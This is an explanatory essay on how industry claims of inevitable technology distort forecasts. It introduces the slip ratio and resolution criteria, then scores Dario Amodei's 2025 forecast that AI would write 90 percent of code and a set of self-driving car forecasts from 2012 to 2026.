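# Industry claims of inevitable technology: how they distorted past timelines and how to correct AI forecasts for them

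## What an inevitability narrative is and how it can distort a forecast

In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on the road in 2020. In September 2026, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that eight had been active in Austin, Texas, over the previous seven days. The year and number Musk gave were both badly wrong, although Tesla does now run a robotaxi service. The company said in July 2026 that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

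Musk's sentence was a timeline forecast, a statement that a named event in a technology's development will happen by a date or within a period. Such forecasts often come with an inevitability narrative, a public story that a technology is certain to arrive and spread, and that the only open question is how soon. These narratives predate the current interest in AI. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) criticized commentators who described technical change as the work of historical laws, and argued that human choices govern which technologies people develop and adopt. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* applies the phrase "inevitability narrative" to AI. These critics mostly worry about politics, but the narrative may also distort forecasts, because people who already believe it may check the date less carefully.

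### Whether, when and unstoppable

People who call a technology inevitable usually make three claims at once: that it will come, that it will come by about a certain time, and that nobody can stop it or should try. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made versions of all three in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He called the progress of AI "inexorable", wrote that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027", and compared AI to a bus that people can steer but cannot stop. Amodei is more careful than many, since he hedges the date and allows that people can steer the technology. Still, the three claims are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

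An inevitability narrative claims that the technology is certain to arrive. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the modern form of this claim to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author. In 1983 Vinge held that a technological "singularity", a point where machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, was more certain than any account of how it would come about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thought such an outcome likely, but pointed out that it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Nobody can guarantee either in advance, so even someone who expects the technology to arrive has grounds to call it probable rather than certain.

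Being sure that a technology will arrive also gives very little information about when. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and argued that technological progress follows a law of acceleration. He concluded that its rate would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Forecasting a date requires evidence about how fast the relevant quantity grows, what remains to be done, and what could slow the work.

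The claim that nobody can stop a technology is a prediction about what people will do, and forecasts often assume it without saying so. "By 2030" usually means "by 2030 if no government steps in". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses described AI as unavoidable, but also described its development as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. These claims cannot both be wholly true. If rules can slow the technology, the date depends on the rules, and the forecaster should say which rules the date assumes.

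Inevitability narratives can also move from claiming that a technology cannot be stopped to claiming that it should not be. An essay in the magazine Prospect describes people concluding that an AI future is inevitable because it is possible, without asking whether it is desirable. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist's article in Discover, reports the usual warning that anyone who resists will become obsolete like the hand weavers, and calls the inevitability argument misleading. A forecaster does not have to decide what society should want, but a date that holds only if everyone stops resisting is a weaker forecast than it looks.

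### Capability, deployment and adoption

Video calling shows why "it will arrive" is too vague to check. The American telephone company AT&T demonstrated a working video telephone, the Picturephone, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It began selling the service to offices in Pittsburgh in 1970, but hardly anyone bought it. Most people made their first video call decades later, on a computer or mobile phone. A forecast in 1964 that video telephones would be on sale by 1970 would have been right, but a forecast that most homes would be using them by then would have been decades too early.

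People often confuse capability, deployment and adoption. Capability means the system can do the task, deployment means users can get it, and adoption means it is in wide use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction for AI. (Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.) The report separates the point when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in products and workflows, and both from the start of societal transformation, when effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable. This last stage can come long after adoption. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains followed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades.

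The same paper warns against assuming the same gap for AI. Software spreads over the internet almost at once, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its 2022 release. Very capable systems might even help deploy themselves. The gap between stages therefore needs its own forecast.

Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing the stages. RAND defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The same split appears within a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers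 to put the machines to work, was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is the time between capability and adoption, and some probably comes from the wording of the question.

### Measuring the error

A common way to describe a missed date is to say how many years late the event was. This is a poor measure, because two years late means one thing for a forecast of one year and quite another for a forecast of twenty. The slip ratio avoids the problem:

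slip ratio = time the event really took ÷ time forecast, both counted from the day of the forecast

Suppose a company says in January 2020 that its product will be on sale in two years, and the product goes on sale in January 2026. The slip ratio is the actual time divided by the forecast time, or 6 ÷ 2 = 3. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on time, and a ratio below 1 means it happened sooner than forecast. If the event has not happened yet, the forecast is an open forecast, and the time elapsed so far gives only a lower bound on the ratio. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis is still open, and its ratio has already passed 4 and goes up every month.

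With several ratios from one source, a reader can tell random error from bias. Suppose a forecaster's last five ratios are 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.25 and 2. The forecasts miss by up to a factor of two, but they miss in both directions and the median forecast is on time, so the error is random. If every ratio were three times as large (1.5, 2.4, 3, 3.75 and 6), the relative scatter would be the same, but the median ratio would be 3. This forecaster is biased, habitually naming dates that are too early.

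Random error and bias call for different treatment. Random error is a reason to widen the range around a date, and averaging many independent forecasts reduces it. Bias is a reason to move the date, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the forecasters share. If a hundred companies each predict that a technology will arrive in a third of the time it actually takes, their forecasts will agree, but the average will be just as early.

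A forecast can predict an event too early or too late, predict one that never happens, or rule out one that does. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a well-known critic of exponential technology forecasts, fitted a curve that levels off to the early figures and expected internet use to settle at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini report that internet use in the United States is now about 92 percent.

While people wait for a technology, it is hard to tell whether it is late or will never come, and sometimes it is still hard to tell afterwards. The home video telephone of 1964 came decades late if a laptop counts, but it never came if only AT&T's device counts. This is why forecasters write resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what would count as the forecast coming true. But Sarma and colleagues suspect that the narrow, checkable criteria on forecasting websites, where many people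 give probabilities for the same question, produce earlier AGI dates than surveys that use a broader definition.

An inevitability narrative distorts a forecast most plainly by setting the probability that the technology never arrives to zero. People who accept the narrative usually do this without having looked at any evidence on the point. They then treat every unfulfilled forecast as merely late, so no amount of waiting can count against the technology.

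### Three suspected causes

Consensus among insiders, the people who work on a technology or have a direct financial stake in it, may distort a forecast. Insiders see results before anyone else, so their agreement is some evidence, but how much depends on whether they reached their views separately. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI laboratories and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, so many forecasts can contain the same mistake. Surveys may add to the problem. Fisher and Severini note that about 68 percent of the respondents to one influential set of polls came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and that people who find the question of human-level AI meaningless are unlikely to answer it. An alternative is to ask superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on political and economic questions. However, they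 generally lack the technical knowledge, and nobody yet has evidence on which kind of expertise matters more for AGI.

Financial incentives may also distort forecasts. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published within weeks of each other in 2024, and found that both present AGI as historically inevitable. One explanation is that such talk keeps a company's valuation up. Barkett accepts this but thinks it incomplete, since the essays also help to establish Amodei and Altman as the people entitled to speak about the future. The pressure to sound certain is not confined to companies. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* observes that venture capitalists want to hear certainty in a sales pitch, and that the National Science Foundation, a public funder of research, wants it too. Investment is still some evidence of sincere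 belief, because people do not usually spend billions on something they privately doubt. But the firms that invest most are often the ones that name the earliest dates, so the spending and the forecast are not independent evidence.

Narrative capture occurs when journalists, officials or forecasters adopt an industry's timetable as their starting point without checking it. The Senate hearings that Leach studied offer something close to a documented case. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that OpenAI's current systems could not yet do so. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. Blumenthal also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and doubted that a pause in development would ever happen.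 Leach chose these passages as representative and did not count how often senators kept the hedges, so they are evidence that capture can happen but don't establish how common it is. Alarming stories can have the same effect as hopeful ones. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that rival accounts of AI each treat its path as predetermined.

Any of these causes would make forecast dates too early. But Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it. An inevitability narrative can therefore speed up development even if it is poor evidence of when AGI will arrive.

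Insiders tend to forecast from the inside view, which relies on details of the project itself, such as the plan, the budget and the last good result. The usual corrective is the outside view, which starts from the record of similar projects. It requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict its outcome, and a base rate, which is how often something happened in that class. If 4 of 20 comparable products reached the market by their announced date, 20 percent is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the next one will. Sarma and colleagues doubt that historical analogies help much with AGI, because nothing like it has happened before. That is a fair objection for AGI, but most of the AI forecasts that people have to act on concern smaller things with plenty of precedents, such as a product launch or a share of customers.

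### The dispute over AI

In the University of Michigan brief *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, Coyne (2026) argues that AI is near a peak of inflated expectations, much like internet companies before the crash of 2000. Coyne adds that many claims about what AI products can do now actually describe what their makers expect them to do later. This is a useful warning about confusing stages of development. But Coyne's evidence for a peak is excitement, investment and talk, which would all be high whether or not the technology went on to deliver.

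The opposing view is that recent AI forecasts were mostly too cautious, and its supporters can point to how far the dates have moved. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought their median date for human-level machine intelligence forward from 2060 to 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070, as shown to users in 2020, to about 2033 in early 2026. These shifts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forecaster who picks an earlier date may have learned something or may just be following a change in general opinion. Comparing a forecast's assumptions with what then happened gives better evidence. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and put the median date at around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that progress since then has been faster than her estimate assumed.

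The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different stages of AI. Cotra estimates what AI systems will be able to do, while Coyne advises public bodies on whether a particular tool will work for them now. Systems can improve faster than forecast while a given office gets little out of them. Some disagreement remains, because Coyne calls the belief that AGI is imminent unfounded, and many of the people who build AI systems hold that belief.

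Someone assessing an AI forecast can make progress without settling the matter if they work in a sensible order. The first step is to restate the announcement, which is usually necessary, as an event with a date and resolution criteria. The next is to review past forecasts, starting with self-driving cars, whose dates slipped by years, then a wider set of technologies that includes the successes, and then studies that scored forecasts in bulk. The assessor can then ask how much insider agreement, money and repetition may have distorted the forecast, and look at how other AI forecasts have turned out. The corrected timeline comes last because it draws on every earlier step.

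## Turning a company's announcement into a forecast that can be checked

In March 2025 Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. People have since called the forecast false, roughly right and, in Amodei's own words, "absolutely true". Much of the disagreement comes from scoring different claims. Anyone who wants to learn from a company's announcement has to settle which claim the speaker made before looking at how it turned out. That takes six steps:

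1. Find the speaker's original words and the date.
2. Note who spoke, to whom, and what the speaker stood to gain.
3. Fix the event, the place where it must happen, the stage (capability, deployment or adoption) and the deadline.
4. Note any probability the speaker gave.
5. Write resolution criteria that a stranger could apply.
6. Write down what would count as a near miss.

### The words and the speaker

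The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) is the transcript of an event on 10 March. Asked about jobs, Amodei said of programming, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", meaning a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he added, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". Human programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, make the main design choices and judge whether the design was secure. The deadline for the 90 percent forecast is therefore 10 September 2025, six months after the event.

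News coverage made Amodei's forecast bolder. Fortune (2025) wrote that week that AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced", which drops "I think" and turns "the code" into all code. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) also left out "I think". *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, a Futurism article reposted on a forum, gave the twelve-month claim a three-month deadline. A scorer who starts from the coverage will therefore find the forecast more wrong than it was.

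Amodei made the forecast at a foreign-policy institute, to about 150 people in the hall and 350 online, rather than in a sales pitch to investors. But the month before, Anthropic, which he co-founded, had launched Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. A forecast that AI would soon write nearly all code was therefore also a forecast of demand for the company's newest product. Amodei also had inside information. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote a low-single-digit percentage of the company's code before that launch. If "the code" meant Anthropic's own, the forecast implied a rise from a few percent to 90 percent in about half a year.

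### What has to happen, and where

Amodei gave a number and a deadline but didn't specify whose code he meant. "The code" could mean Anthropic's, since he introduced the claim with "what we are finding", or everyone's, since the question was about jobs in general and he soon went on to what would happen "in every industry". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 assessment by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, adopts the Anthropic reading and calls it charitable.

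The event is easier to define. Amodei forecast that AI would write 90 percent of the lines of code, not that it would do 90 percent of a programmer's work, since he listed tasks that programmers would still have to do. The stage is adoption, because he said that AI would be writing the code, not just that it would be able to, so a demonstration would not fulfill the forecast.

He gave no probability for this forecast. The "70 or 80 percent confidence" in the transcript refers to a different claim, that AI models would match Nobel Prize winners in two, three or maybe four years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a document that Anthropic sent to the White House in the same month, in which the company expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic and its chief executive therefore gave different dates for much the same event within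 weeks, and a scorer has to say which forecast is being scored.

When a speaker gives no probability, a scorer can infer one, as long as the scorer shows the inference. Redwood Research took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean an even chance by about four and a half months and about a 65 percent chance by six, which leaves 35 percent for a miss. Suppose a doubter had put the chance of a miss at 80 percent. Because the forecast missed, the doubter gave the actual outcome 80 ÷ 35, or about 2.3, times as much probability as Amodei implicitly did. Forecasters measure this lead in bits, where one bit means giving the outcome twice the probability. Here the lead is log₂(2.3), or about 1.2 bits. The Redwood assessment's author, who had doubted the forecast, claimed a modest lead of a little over one bit.

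### Resolution criteria and near misses

A count of lines of code may cover only code that engineers "merge", or accept into the shared codebase, or it may also cover scripts that they run once and throw away. The Redwood criteria count the kind of code that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, probably as measured by what they commit to the company's repositories. The criteria exclude code that AI produces while in training, and probably one-off scripts. They include code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, if it is the kind of code a person might have written.

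A near miss also needs a definition. For this forecast, a fair one might be a share of at least 80 percent on the deadline, or 90 percent by 10 March 2026, which is twice the forecast time. Without such a rule, the verdict depends on the scorer's impression. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), for example, John Gruber returned to the forecast, which he had saved expecting to laugh at it a year later, and decided that Amodei had been wrong mainly in oversimplifying.

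### Five readings, five scores

The dated evidence on AI's share of merged code across Anthropic is fairly good. The Redwood assessment, which drew partly on private conversations with employees, put the share at about 50 percent in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reported a company-wide figure of 70 to 90 percent in January 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "more than 80%" for May 2026.

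LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) appeared on 27 October, soon after the company filed to sell shares to the public, and its headline says Claude now writes 90 percent of Claude's own code. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gives the wording of an amended filing, which says Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. If this figure and May's "more than 80%" measure the same thing, the share passed 90 percent between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. "More than 80%" could include 90, but a company with 90 percent to report would hardly have written 80.

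Anthropic also has a financial interest in what its filing says. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in all. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and a high share of AI-written code helps to sell that plan. But a false statement of fact in a share prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the reported share of AI-written code is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

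There is little evidence for the whole software industry, and it is old. Fortune cited a figure of about 30 percent for Microsoft, from April 2025, and a study in the journal Science that put AI's share of new Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub at about 29 percent. Both figures are far below 90 percent, so the forecast, read as a claim about the whole industry, failed on its deadline. They don't show where the industry stands now, because programmers have since adopted much better tools.

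Even at Anthropic, Claude's share of the work is smaller than its share of the lines of code. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported in September that Claude did 26 percent of the tasks in developing the company's new models by itself, up from 0 percent in February. The gap between that and the 90 percent figure for lines is partly because lines now take much less effort to produce. Anthropic reported that the average daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If people wrote a tenth of that, each would still be writing about four and a half times as many lines as in 2024. They probably aren't, but the 90 percent figure alone doesn't rule it out. Anthropic warned in June that an earlier, eightfold rise in lines almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

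The slip ratios below use six months as the time forecast, which is the generous choice.

| Reading | Evidence | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90 percent by October 2025 | At most about 1.2 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably nearer 90 than 50 percent in October 2025 | About 1.2 or more |
| Merged code across Anthropic | Above 80 percent in May 2026, above 90 in September | About 2.3 to 3 |
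| Code across the software industry | About 30 percent in the latest figures, from January 2026 or earlier | Open; about 3.5 if still unmet in December 2026 |
| Work of developing Anthropic's models | 26 percent in figures from September 2026 | Open; about 3 or more |

Using the midpoint of Amodei's range, four and a half months, raises the ratio for merged code across Anthropic to between 3.1 and 4. On that reading the forecast also fails both near-miss tests, because the share was about 50 percent a month after the deadline and apparently still below 90 percent in May 2026.

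Merged code across Anthropic seems the best reading of the forecast. It matches what people usually mean by writing code, Anthropic has published figures for it, and it gives Amodei the benefit of the doubt about where the forecast applied. On this reading, the forecast was eight to twelve months too early but right about the direction of the trend. The Redwood assessment, though sceptical, guessed in October 2025 that the event would take nine to fifteen months, which was, if anything, also slightly too early.

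### Hit or miss, or how late?

The AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs prominent public predictions about AI and grades them as hits or misses. Its issue of 4 September 2026 lists eleven forecasts, five of them settled. The one hit was the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Amodei's forecast is among the four misses.

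That verdict is correct for merged code across Anthropic and for the industry. Hit-or-miss scoring is hard to evade, and it suits someone whose decision depended on the date. An employer who stopped hiring programmers for autumn 2025 because of the forecast would have been short of them, whatever happened a year later.

But a miss by a year gets the same mark as a miss by thirty. The Ledger also marks Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss, and a reader cannot tell from the marks which event came soon after its date. Hit-or-miss scoring also rewards forecasters for choosing dates that are too late. A forecaster who says "by 2060" about everything will get many hits but be of no use, and the score won't show that the events happened decades early.

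The slip ratio shows how late or early an event came, and readers can apply it to the next announcement from the same source. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that readers would have done well to treat an AI company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, a slip ratio of 1 to 3. If Amodei's forecast is taken to mean merged code across Anthropic, its slip ratio is near the top of that range.

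Delay scoring can't give a final ratio to a forecast whose event never happens. Suppose a company makes three one-year forecasts. Two come true, after 18 months and two years, and the third is still open after six years. The average ratio for the two finished forecasts is 1.75. Counting the open forecast at its lower bound of 6 raises the average to at least about 3.2. Delay scores therefore have to include open forecasts, and should probably be reported as a median, which is 2 here and stays at 2 however long the third forecast takes. Ratios also don't show the length of the delay. A ratio of three means a delay of one year for a six-month forecast and twenty years for a ten-year forecast.

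### How restating goes wrong

Some forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. Michigan Public quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicting in April 2025 that for one project, "in the next year probably", AI would do "maybe half the development". With "probably", "maybe" and an undefined "development", almost any outcome fits. Amodei's twelve-month claim has the same defect, because "may" without a probability fits any outcome. Such statements should not be scored. Scorers should also avoid penalizing precise forecasts. The Redwood assessment raises the concern that grading Amodei's forecast would teach executives to avoid specific ones, and it praises Amodei for making it.

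Speakers also change a forecast after making it. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range that includes both meeting and missing a forecast of 90 percent. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. In early 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic, although the company's later figure for May was only "more than 80%". Amodei was right to add that lines of code are a "very weak criterion", and that many critics had mistaken the forecast for one about jobs. But he had narrowed it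 from "the code" to the code of some teams, and only the narrower versions came true near the deadline.

Critics also judge predictions by evidence about something else. The Futurism article based its verdict partly on research that AI slowed software engineers down, but that research doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger grades this prediction by counting radiologists, and records a miss because their numbers rose. The count is a fair test of Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether the software reads scans better than they do.

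A scorer who knows the outcome can nearly always find a reading of the announcement that supports the score they want. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports both that Claude takes part in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development and that it reaches a high level of autonomy in only 26 percent of the tasks, so admirers and critics can each pick the number that suits their view. The remedy is to write the criteria before looking at the data. When it is too late for that, as it is here, the scorer can at least publish every plausible reading with its score.

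A success rate can mislead even when each forecast is scored correctly, because it depends on which forecasts are included. The AI Forecast Ledger is meant to log "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold, so its success rate of one in five is not a base rate for company forecasts in general. Its list had twelve entries in the issue of 15 August 2026 and eleven three weeks later, when an open forecast about AI agents earning revenue was no longer included. People also remember Musk's promise of a million robotaxis better than any modest self-driving target that a rival met.

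A better sample includes every dated forecast a source made over a fixed period, or at least every one in the same document. In the Council transcript, besides the claims about code and Nobel Prize winners, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year. That level is for systems that could help an unskilled person make biological weapons. Very few people have quoted this forecast, but it belongs in the record as much as the one about code.

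## Scoring the self-driving forecasts of 2012 to 2026

Self-driving cars are a good place to start scoring because many executives publicly predicted dates for them, and nearly all of those dates have passed. The technology also works, within limits, so some of what executives predicted has happened. Below, a forecast that names only a year falls due on 31 December of that year, and open forecasts are measured up to 5 December 2026.

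### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 software either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the person must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may look away but must take over on request. Level 4 cars, such as today's robotaxis, need nobody to take over but work only within set limits, typically a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could.

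Forecasters often left out the SAE level or used another scale. In December 2015 Elon Musk promised "complete autonomy", which Electrek (2015) explained as Level 4 on the scale that the US road-safety regulator then used. Level 4 was the top of that scale and meant that the car drove itself for an entire trip, so Musk was promising something close to SAE Level 5.

### What people forecast

In September 2012, California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a law letting companies test self-driving cars on public roads. The Mountain View Voice (2012) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at the signing that you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. Three years later, a reporter asked Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, when people would be able to buy such a car. According to Fortune (2015), Urmson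 indicated four years and said the goal was for his 12-year-old son not to need a driver's license.

In December 2015, the Chinese search company Baidu said it would let the public ride in driverless cars within three years and start mass production within five, according to Caixin's *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years* (2015). Later accounts usually describe this as a promise to sell driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020, a harder goal.

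A week after Baidu's forecast, Musk predicted that Tesla vehicles would drive themselves in two years. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, described a car that could drive in any condition and on any road. In October 2015, Musk had estimated three years and suggested that people could gauge progress in AI by whether their own predictions were moving closer. By that measure, his shorter estimate would indicate rapid progress that autumn, but nothing on the road supports this. In January 2016, he tweeted that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York (Fortune, 2016). In October 2016, he set the goal of a drive from Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017, with nobody touching the car even to charge it (quoted in Brown, 2021, *Hands at 10 and 2*).

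The established companies were hardly more careful. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in ride services by 2021, with sales to consumers later (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Its press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), described a "high-volume" SAE Level 4 vehicle. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides across the country within five years. In the same essay, which survives in a reprint (Zimmer, in *Lyft Co-Founder*), he predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025. Fortune (2016) led with that prediction.

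General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it planned to launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quotes the condition that GM's president, Dan Ammann, attached: "If we continue on our current rate of change". That condition left open the main uncertainty in the forecast, which was whether progress would continue at that rate.

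Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, made its boldest public forecast in a joint announcement with Jaguar Land Rover (2018). The carmaker said that it would build up to 20,000 electric I-PACE cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, from 2020 to 2022, enough for a potential one million trips a day. In April 2019, Musk forecast a million robotaxis. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes the full sentence, in which he gives the timeline as a year, then perhaps a year and three months, and finally "next year for sure". In July 2025, he said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous ride-hailing to about half the US population by the end of the year. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* lists that forecast alongside his earlier ones.

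Some forecasters were more cautious, including most car executives, who in 2015 thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away. By March 2016 Urmson had moved towards their view. The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) reported Urmson telling an audience at the SXSW festival that the wait might be three years or thirty, and was "a bit of both". Urmson meant that the cars would arrive place by place. Three years later, after leaving Google to found the self-driving company Aurora, Urmson predicted a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and 30 to 50 years until they were everywhere (interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*). A 2021 scorecard by Gizmodo Australia picks out two other cautious forecasts, both from 2017. Honda aimed to sell a Level 3 car by 2020, and the consultancy McKinsey thought Level 4 vehicles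 would probably appear in limited areas within five years.

### Driverless cars at the end of 2026

Waymo became the first company to open a driverless service to the public when it launched one in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020 (Rinehart 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). Anyone can now hail its cars in 13 to 15 US cities, depending on how you count neighbouring areas. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton 2026) counted 14 in September.

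Waymo's cars drove 3.90 million miles a week without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026, and a total of 271.3 million since 2020, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The company publishes these figures about three months late. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses newer figures from California's regulator, which cover only that state. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there in the third quarter, slightly fewer than in the second, but September was its busiest month yet, at about 51,000 rides a day.

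In their best week, in October 2026, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor aboard. Most of the company's driverless driving is in Austin, where it reported 438,000 miles for the week ending 18 October, slightly above Waymo's spring average in the city. Nationwide, Waymo drives about seven times as far as Tesla, although Musk declared on the basis of these results that the race "was never a real contest". Texas records from September show 420 autonomous Teslas, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. If all of them had worked in Austin in the week ending 18 October, each would have driven about 150 miles a day, so the active fleet there must have been larger than the eight cars counted in September.

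On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and it was not the first time this had happened (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five of the operating areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of the year, and the first had lasted more than two months.

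The table scores fourteen of the forecasts against this record.

| Forecast | Event | Stage | Deadline | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | People can ride | Deployment | September 2017 | Waymo, Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Urmson, October 2015 | Self-driving car on sale | Deployment | October 2019 | No Level 4 car on general sale | Open, at least 2.8 |
| Baidu, December 2015 | Public can ride | Deployment | December 2018 | Driverless rides in a Beijing park, May 2021 | 1.8 |
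| Musk, December 2015 | Car drives itself on any road | Capability | December 2017 | Not reached | Open, at least 5.5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume Level 4 car in ride service | Deployment | 2021 | Ford abandoned it | Open, at least 1.9 |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are driverless | Adoption | September 2021 | Far off | Open, at least 2.0 |
| Musk, October 2016 | Coast to coast with no human touch | Capability | 2017 | Done about nine years later, but people did the charging | Open, at least 8.4 |
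| Honda, 2017 | Level 3 car on sale | Deployment | 2020 | March 2021 | About 1.1 |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Level 4 vehicles in limited areas | Deployment | 2022 | October 2020 | About 0.7 |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | Deployment | 2019 | GM abandoned it | Open, at least 4.3 |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars in service | Deployment | 2022 | Under 4,000 cars in September 2026 | Open, at least 1.8 |
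| Musk, April 2019 | A million robotaxis | Deployment | 2020 | Hundreds | Open, at least 4.5 |
| Urmson, June 2019 | A few hundred or thousand vehicles | Deployment | June 2024 | Several hundred by then | At most 1 |
| Musk, July 2025 | Ride-hailing for half the US population | Deployment | 2025 | Not reached | Open, at least 3.1 |

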